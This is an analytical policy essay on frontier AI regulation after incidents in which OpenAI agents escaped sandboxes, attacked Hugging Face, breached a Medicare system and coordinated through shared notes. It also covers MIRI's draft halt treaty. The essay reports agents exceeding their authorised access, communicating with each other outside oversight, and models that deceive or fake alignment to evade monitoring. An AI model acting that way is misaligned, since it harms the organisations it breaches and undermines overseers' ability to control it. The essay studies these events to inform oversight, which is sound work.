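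OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgment calls during editing.

One commenter on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that nobody should call a report produced under these terms independent. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Given how unflattering the findings were, OpenAI probably did not stop the investigators from being candid. The limited scope is a more serious problem, because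 even candid investigators can miss the most important failure if it lies outside the agreed questions.

### What OpenAI stopped

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. It still had not found every copy, and on 29 July it shut down another version that had been receiving little traffic.

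Wider pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run of this kind had stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and soon said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

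At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

The August pause is over. By mid-November OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests it had also lifted at least part of the September pause. Its customers therefore waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

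These decisions are evidence that a developer can act on a propensity test. OpenAI gave up a profitable release after seeing that a model did not stay within its limits. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as failure and when it was safe to continue. It had a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly, and outsiders could not easily check whether the problem was fixed.

### Did regulators have anything to act on?

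Those who doubt that regulators can cope can point out that none detected either breach. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report by 16 July, but the evidence tying the attack to OpenAI was inside OpenAI. In Australia, even the AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. An agency can't do much to supervise a company if it learns about failures only when the company chooses to report them.

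The same facts can support a more hopeful view. The agents left many records, and three outsiders learned a lot from them in six days. OpenAI's staff had noticed several of the warnings before the attack, so a law could have required them to pass those warnings on.

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders had evidence that agents had taken control of a system they were not supposed to control. If a law had required developers to report such cases within 48 hours, the deadline in the recent proposals for California, officials would have had a report by 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With the 15 days that California now allows for most critical incidents, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

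An official who received the early report might well have agreed with OpenAI's engineers, who had more information and thought their repairs were good enough to resume testing. But the official would only have needed to judge whether the agents could still get out, not whether the model was aligned. Outside testers could have tried to find a way out before OpenAI restarted the tests. They could have been wrong, as AISI was about its own tests that month, but they would have had a reason to look for the weakness that the agents found on 8 July.

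A regulator with access to training records might have seen the problem even earlier. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become much more common as training went on. OpenAI found this only after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An inspector could have missed it too, but an official with the power to stop training would at least have had evidence to justify doing so.

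The Medicare breach is a weaker example of what a reporting duty could prevent. The agent had finished long before OpenAI found out, so a 48-hour deadline would only have brought the warning about four weeks sooner, and someone in government would still have had to read it. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said the same.

In November the Australian government proposed standards that would require frontier AI companies to report incidents promptly and accept independent evaluation, with a new AI safety regulator to enforce them. A parliamentary committee later recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. The committee would also stop regulators from using some of the information in companies' reports to penalise them, though regulators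 could still investigate independently. That protection should make companies more willing to report, but it could also let them escape penalties for failures that nobody else can prove. None of these proposals is law yet.

MIRI could accept most of this and still object that the agents made detection easy. They wrote their plans on a shared message board and mostly did not try to hide them from people. A reporting duty is much less useful if a system can hide incidents from its developer.

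### The incidents nobody has found

The public record contains only incidents that someone detected. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times reports that the data goes back to November 2025. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

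Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, though outsiders can't tell how thorough its search was.

A regulator could estimate how many incidents a company had missed by also collecting reports from victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's review finds 80 incidents and that victims independently detect 10, including 8 that the review also found. The review then probably catches about 80% of incidents, so the total would be about 100. The developer and victims together know of 82, which leaves about 18 that nobody has found.

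This method assumes that the two searches are independent. But large, clumsy attacks are easier for both sides to notice, so their lists would overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate would be too low. It would be most likely to miss quiet breaches, especially at organisations like Services Australia, which went 84 days without noticing a breach of its own portal.

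## Proposals to build regulatory capacity in steps

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company should have outsiders working inside it permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

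Two things had convinced him. AI systems have started helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer. He also thinks a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

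His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
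3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Amodei does not want a halt. He thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan depends on small failures teaching people enough to prevent a large one, which Christiano thinks is possible and Soares disputes.

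### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

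Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, has less freedom because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

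This is a clear improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI limited to seven agreed questions and a fixed period. People who work at a company for months can follow a problem beyond their initial questions, and they learn things from informal conversations with staff. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have heard that agents were leaving notes for one another, and asked why nobody had stopped them.

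The ban on seeing the architecture could be a serious gap, because evaluators may not know to ask whether a design makes a model harder to monitor. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out, and some designs may leave less of it to read. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, notes that OpenAI claims to have evidence that one such design, the looped transformer, did not make monitoring much harder, and wants Congress to ask which experiments OpenAI ran.

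According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it generally tries to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. The worry has some basis, since the evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

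Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are also too few to audit a frontier lab. He says Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks get whole teams. Anthropic's search for escaped agents, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people each reading 100 a day, 250 days a year, would need about 61 years to read them all.

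Instead of reading all 9.2 million transcripts, the evaluators could read a random sample of 3,000 in five days. If they found no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the transcripts contained one. But there could still be up to about 9,000 failures in the full set. To find rare failures, the evaluators would need AI to do most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

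A company can also withdraw access that it granted voluntarily. One reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, points out that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then narrow access once an audit threatened to constrain its training. Another replies that bank examiners have a legal right of entry, so banks can't really refuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown some reluctance. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open.

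Embedded evaluators are best placed to judge whether a company follows its own procedures. Amodei also wants them to help assess alignment, and Anthropic expects them to recognise when an evaluation is going wrong, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. Nobody can do that reliably yet. Working inside the company gives METR's staff better evidence, but they face the same scientific problem as Anthropic's researchers.

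### Safety cases before training

At the end of September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The team would have to submit a safety case before starting a frontier run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

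A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That would not have prevented the events of July, because OpenAI's on-call staff answered the June alert and advised that the test could continue.

Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a finished system, as in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers should also explain why a system is safe enough to develop. But before training there is no finished model to test, so the argument has to rest mostly on whether the developer could contain the model and notice if it misbehaved.

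Those questions are easier to judge than a model's goals. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it relies heavily on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It believes frontier training should have no live internet access, and it continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. An outside inspector could repeat such a test, but the model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox and might find an exit they missed.

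OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability makes AI systems complex in new ways, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI itself decides whether a case is good enough, with oversight from a board committee. A government could turn this into approval regulation by giving its own official a veto. That official could competently refuse a training run with a leaky sandbox, but would know no more than OpenAI about whether the model has a hidden objective.

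In a later post, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might track capability more closely than a compute threshold does, but it would be harder for outsiders to check. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

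### What the companies have agreed

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is not legally enforceable, but it leaves room to turn these measures into law later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

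Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Auditors would assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a company can faithfully operate controls that are too weak, and California's SB 53 has the same problem. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

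Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a shared standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, shows how companies could build on this in stages. Developers would pause work when a model failed certain tests. At first they would do so only under public pressure, and then under an agreement with each other. Later, a single auditor might test every developer's models, and all developers would pause if any model failed. Finally, the law might require the tests and pauses. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

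| Proposal | Progress by early December 2026 | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff at Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| Safety cases before training | OpenAI says it has introduced them | OpenAI's managers and board committee |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Each company and the auditor it works with |
| Shared industry standards | Three companies plan a new body | Not settled |
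| Cooperation with China | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline | The two governments |
| Binding federal law | None | Nobody yet |

The political response to proposals for a slowdown has been unfavorable. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

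### Why start with weak rules?

In roughly this order, the proposals would have governments require companies to disclose what they are doing, acquire the power to stop them in an emergency, and tighten the rules as regulators learn more. Disclosure comes first because a regulator needs information before it can use emergency powers well, and its staff learn by working through that information. The FDA developed in much this way between 1906 and 1962.

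Someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence can also support this approach. Officials enforcing a ban would need to know who owns large numbers of chips and who is training what, and a reporting law would start collecting that information. Published test results and whistleblower protection would also make the public more likely to learn of a frightening failure while there is still time to act. A weak law does little to make a misaligned model safer, so on this view it is mainly useful as preparation.

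Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested a minimum version in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024). Companies would tell the public what their internal systems can do, and would publish a document explaining what goals each system is supposed to have and why they believe it has them. If a company's only argument was that its tests had found no deception, everyone could see how weak that argument was. This would make the companies' ignorance public without requiring an official to judge whether a model was aligned.

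### How weak rules could backfire

A weak law might make people think the problem is solved. After the accord, which nobody can enforce, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Legislators who have passed one AI bill may also feel less need for another. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a larger one.

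A weak disclosure law could do more harm than good if it made legislators complacent about passing a strong law later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disclosure law raises the chance that officials notice a serious warning in time from 30% to 60%. If legislators have a 50% chance of responding to a warning with a strong law, the overall chance of getting one rises from 15% to 30%. But if complacency cuts that 50% to 20%, the overall chance is only 12%, lower than with no disclosure law. The two effects balance at 25%, so in this example the disclosure law is worth having unless it cuts legislators' chance of responding by half or more.

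Campaigners also have limited time, and may spend it on a weak bill when they could have won a strong one. This objection is stronger against years of lobbying than against a public statement of support, which takes almost no time and often doesn't compete with a stronger bill.

Rules can also make safety staff work on the wrong problem. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells the story of Alice, who works on safety at an AI company. Her new model is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, so the regulator won't approve it. She thinks this hardly matters and wants to investigate capabilities that worry her much more. Her manager says she will lose her job unless she works only on the regulator's demand. The rules became law before the dangerous technique existed, and everyone involved knows they are out of date.

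This could plausibly happen under a law that prescribes particular tests, but it is less likely under one that mainly requires companies to report what they know, since Alice could put her real worry in the report. But even with flexible rules, thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He thinks Anthropic has already produced one framework for California's law and another that it takes seriously.

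The same collection of stories suggests that officials favour what they can easily understand over what is safe, as when they refuse to let a small team run a harmless experiment. Its real example is American environmental law, which has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable projects. If officials had to publish their decisions, outsiders could notice the bias but not necessarily correct it. A disclosure law does less harm in such cases because nobody needs permission to run the experiment.

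In another of its stories, a law requires a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation, and the useful open-source models disappear. The biggest companies' profits double because everyone has to buy AI from them. Kokotajlo shares some of this worry. He feared that companies would shape evaluation rules so that a pause spared the large developers that most needed to stop, and says that disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He prefers some more complicated proposals to a simple pause, but concedes that a pause would be harder for companies to corrupt.

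Laws can reduce this advantage for large companies by exempting small developers, as California's revenue threshold largely does. A disclosure duty also costs far less than a licence. But the companies proposing the autumn measures are among the leading developers, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. They would benefit if their current practices became the legal standard.

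Dean Ball warns about locking in early mistakes. Legislators write rules around the technology they know, and companies then hire staff and buy tools to comply, which gives them a reason to resist changes. Lawmakers could set an expiry date or let an agency update the technical details. To address the same problem, Amodei would make federal law mostly a minimum, so that states can go further where Congress got something wrong. That would help if a federal rule were too weak, but a state couldn't fix one that required useless work.

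A deeper objection is that governments may be worse than companies at managing long-term risk. Tabarrok compares a company to a retiring farmer, who won't ruin the soil in his last season because that would lower the price of his farm. A politician about to leave office has no equivalent asset to sell. But the comparison works only when the owner bears the loss. An AI company can't lose more than it is worth, so if it caused far greater harm, other people would bear the rest.

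Kokotajlo accepts that regulation often goes badly, but thinks a world without it is even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered by quoting Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are wrong. In that case, a rash intervention could ruin a future that would have gone well. Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would count against operating on a patient who would probably die otherwise. Ngo's point is a strong argument against powers that governments could abuse or never give back, but a much weaker one against making companies report accidents.

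### What Congress might do

According to 80,000 Hours, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes a contested bill usually needs to proceed. But Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House would have to join the Democrats.

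The host of its podcast, Rob Wiblin, therefore expects progress mainly on measures that both parties like, such as protecting models from theft and perhaps whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and emergency shut-offs. Congress could fund CAISI, the American testing body, through a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto. Its committees could also question company staff under oath without the president's signature. Wiblin would ask, for instance, whether they had run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish.

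Most of these measures would help the state see what companies are doing, but they fall well short of what the companies say they want. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier AI more broadly. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

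### Can regulators learn fast enough?

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post estimates that the United States would take four to six years to turn a new bill into an enforceable rule. After Congress passes a law, an agency still has to find money and staff, then spend 12 to 24 months consulting on the details, and companies can sue.

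Europe's experience supports that estimate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce such rules until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. California was quicker, passing SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed the previous bill, but its auditor registration rule doesn't apply until 2029.

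OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, about two and a half months later. At that rate, it would release 19 to 29 models during a four-to-six-year legislative process. The number of releases is a crude measure because some models improve little on the last. But the improvements can be large. For example, GPT-6 Astra reliably solved the AISI cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed.

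Expertise can grow faster than legal powers. The year after the UK set up AISI, it was testing models before their release. METR says it secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. A government could therefore pay for testers, and place them in companies that agree, well before it finishes writing a law.

A crisis can also speed up legislation. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post points out that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID pandemic. Wiblin thinks another shocking incident might make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. But many of them would know little about AI, so he wants people to draft good laws now. His plan depends on a warning severe enough to change the president's mind but mild enough to survive, and MIRI doubts that anyone can count on one.

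Slowing the companies down would also give regulators more time to learn. Suppose a new agency takes two years to become competent, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. Task length would double six times while the agency was learning, making tasks 64 times as long. If the slowdown stretched the doubling time to eight months, task length would double only three times, making tasks 8 times as long. The agency would still be behind, but it would be learning about systems much closer to the ones it would have to judge.

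The delays so far are much shorter than the extra years that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic has put off the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and it would have to do so almost nine times to gain even one year. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

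## MIRI's draft treaty to halt development

A company that slows down alone has to guess what its rivals will do. A treaty could set the same limits for every company and let each country check that the others comply. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries to stop the development of more capable general AI until it can continue safely, which might take decades. The team admits that neither government is worried enough to sign the treaty, and offers it as a goal to work towards.

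### What the treaty would ban

The treaty would ban the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and leave small ones alone.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
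| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large chip clusters |
| Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis | Allowed |
| Research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

The ban starts at a low threshold, a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's heavier duties and a hundredth of the figure in California's SB 53. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models, since developers have published many of them and nobody can recall them, but nobody could train them much further. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI explains that it chose the limits under fundamental uncertainty about how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

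An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. It would appoint a director-general to run a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would do most of the daily work.

A developer planning a medium-sized run would give these staff its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if they saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

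### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to find than software. The treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owner could still use the chips remotely, as cloud customers do now. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which training would be banned, so training a banned model would be impractical for a group that stayed under the chip limit.

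Countries would have 120 days to register all their larger clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

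Inside a data centre, inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one, so inspectors could connect the chips with cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for running a model. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work that the operator had declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips might take two to five years to develop, so at first people would have to be on site.

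The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work. It uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to check that nuclear material stays where governments say it is.

### Why a halt looks easier to regulate

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the finished model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit it by the amount of computation used. They add that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". An inspector under the treaty would mostly check how many chips a site has, whether they are on, and how long they have been training, none of which requires judging a model's goals.

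Inspectors who disagreed about such questions could settle them by counting again. American and Chinese inspectors who count the chips in the same hall should get the same number, even if their governments distrust each other. By contrast, when AISI and OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits, they got opposite rankings and had no agreed way to decide which test mattered more. The treaty's rules would also be unusually easy to follow, since anyone could read the limits and see when the council changed them.

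A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop many harmless models, and it would miss a dangerous one if somebody found a way to train it with less compute. MIRI accepts stopping harmless models because it thinks missing a dangerous one could kill everyone.

### Inspections and force

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

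But the council can act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap, because they are the two countries most able to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues believe both will insist on using their own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, or there was no time to try them, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. These penalties would apply even to countries that had never signed. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over its large chip clusters or destroy them.

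### Where the experts come back

Finding secret data centres would fall mostly to intelligence agencies, which would still have to judge uncertain evidence. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and below 100 the search might become quite difficult. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but finding those with fewer than 100 is expected to take up to two years, according to an appendix.

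Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, ended up at a secret site, they could break the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. That alone would not be a disaster, because the public already uses models trained with more computation. Matching the models that took the most computation to train would take much longer, unless training methods improved.

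As training methods have improved, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. The table shows what would happen if that continued during a halt, using a hypothetical frontier model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods.

| Years of further progress | Training time on 16 unmonitored chips | Training time on 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
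| 0 | 1,000 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 111 years | 1.8 years |
| 4 | 12 years | 72 days |
| 6 | 16 months | 8 days |

Progress would probably slow once nobody could test new methods at full scale, and small clusters may lack the memory for such a large model. But progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A halt that had to last decades would fail if methods kept improving at the old rate for many years, so governments would have to stop people from discovering better methods as well as count chips.

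Enforcing the draft treaty's limits on research would require more expert judgment than counting chips. The treaty restricts research into methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for general-purpose AI, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. It also restricts research into better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. Officials would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop.

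Suppose hospital researchers find a way to train a model to read scans with a tenth of the usual data. The treaty encourages medical AI, but the same method might work on a language model. An official would have to predict its effect at a scale where the treaty forbids anyone to test it. She could not undo a mistaken decision to allow publication, but banning everything that might generalise would stop a lot of useful science. In an online discussion of the draft, a member of the team conceded that they did not yet have good answers about the details of these rules.

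Governments could interview the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But an interviewer would need to understand the research well enough to recognise a dangerous idea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers and an entirely new approach would be much harder to find.

The models that the treaty leaves running pose another problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that checking what a running model was working on would be far harder. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems had started helping to build their successors. If he is right, inspectors would have to tell whether a model in a permitted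 data centre was helping a customer with ordinary software or designing a better training method. A treaty signed now would require more of this judgment than one signed in 2025.

The technical staff would also have to decide when to lower the limits. They would test the medium-sized models that the treaty allows, and if those models became unexpectedly capable, the director-general could lower the limits at once. After thirty days, either the United States or China could veto the change. The need for consensus makes it as hard for one government to strengthen the treaty as to weaken it. A government whose companies stood to lose could object, perhaps correctly, that the test results were not convincing.

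Finally, the director-general could grant exceptions for activities "deemed safe", including medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Some of these exceptions could allow training that the treaty otherwise bans. This is approval regulation on a small scale, since someone must still decide that a system is safe. That is easier when the system only drives a car, but if a developer wanted a large general model for safety research, the director-general would have to judge whether that model was safe, which is the kind of decision the treaty tries to avoid.

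### Can lawyers define what is banned?

Before MIRI published its draft, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argued that many proposed bans could not work because they define the banned AI by its outcome, for example as AI that could lead to human extinction. Nobody could prove that a system met this definition until it was too late to enforce the law. Nuclear agreements instead use thresholds that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

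MIRI's draft defines superintelligence in the way the lawyer criticises, as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But inspectors would rarely have to apply this definition, because another clause treats unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government would only have to prove how much computation a developer had used, whatever the developer intended.

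The lawyer would probably not be satisfied, because the same post calls compute caps a blunt proxy that company lawyers will learn to get around. The limit in MIRI's draft applies to each run, so those lawyers might ask whether five runs in a row, each just below it, count as one. The post argues for banning dangerous abilities instead, such as self-replication and systematic deception. But somebody would have to test for them, and a model that was good at deception might pass. The loophole in MIRI's draft is easier to close, because inspectors from both countries can refuse any run above 10²² FLOP, including one that looks like part of a series.

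Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement. He asks whether a coding agent would count as self-improving if it improved a training pipeline, or if it ran experiments and picked the best results. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but people who disagree with him on both points would still need an answer to his question.

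MIRI's draft avoids the question for new models, since a training run uses the same computation whether people or AI agents designed it. But both of Lorica's examples could happen with an existing model that the treaty allows people to run, and officials would then have to decide whether the agent was doing restricted research.

### Would a pause make things worse?

Some opponents expect a pause to increase the danger, partly because chips would pile up in the meantime. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added computing power at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to study each step.

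This is a good objection to a pause that covers only software. MIRI's draft also restricts research on AI chips and lets the council cap their annual production. If the council set no cap, factories could still produce large numbers of the old chips, so the sudden jump would be smaller but might not disappear.

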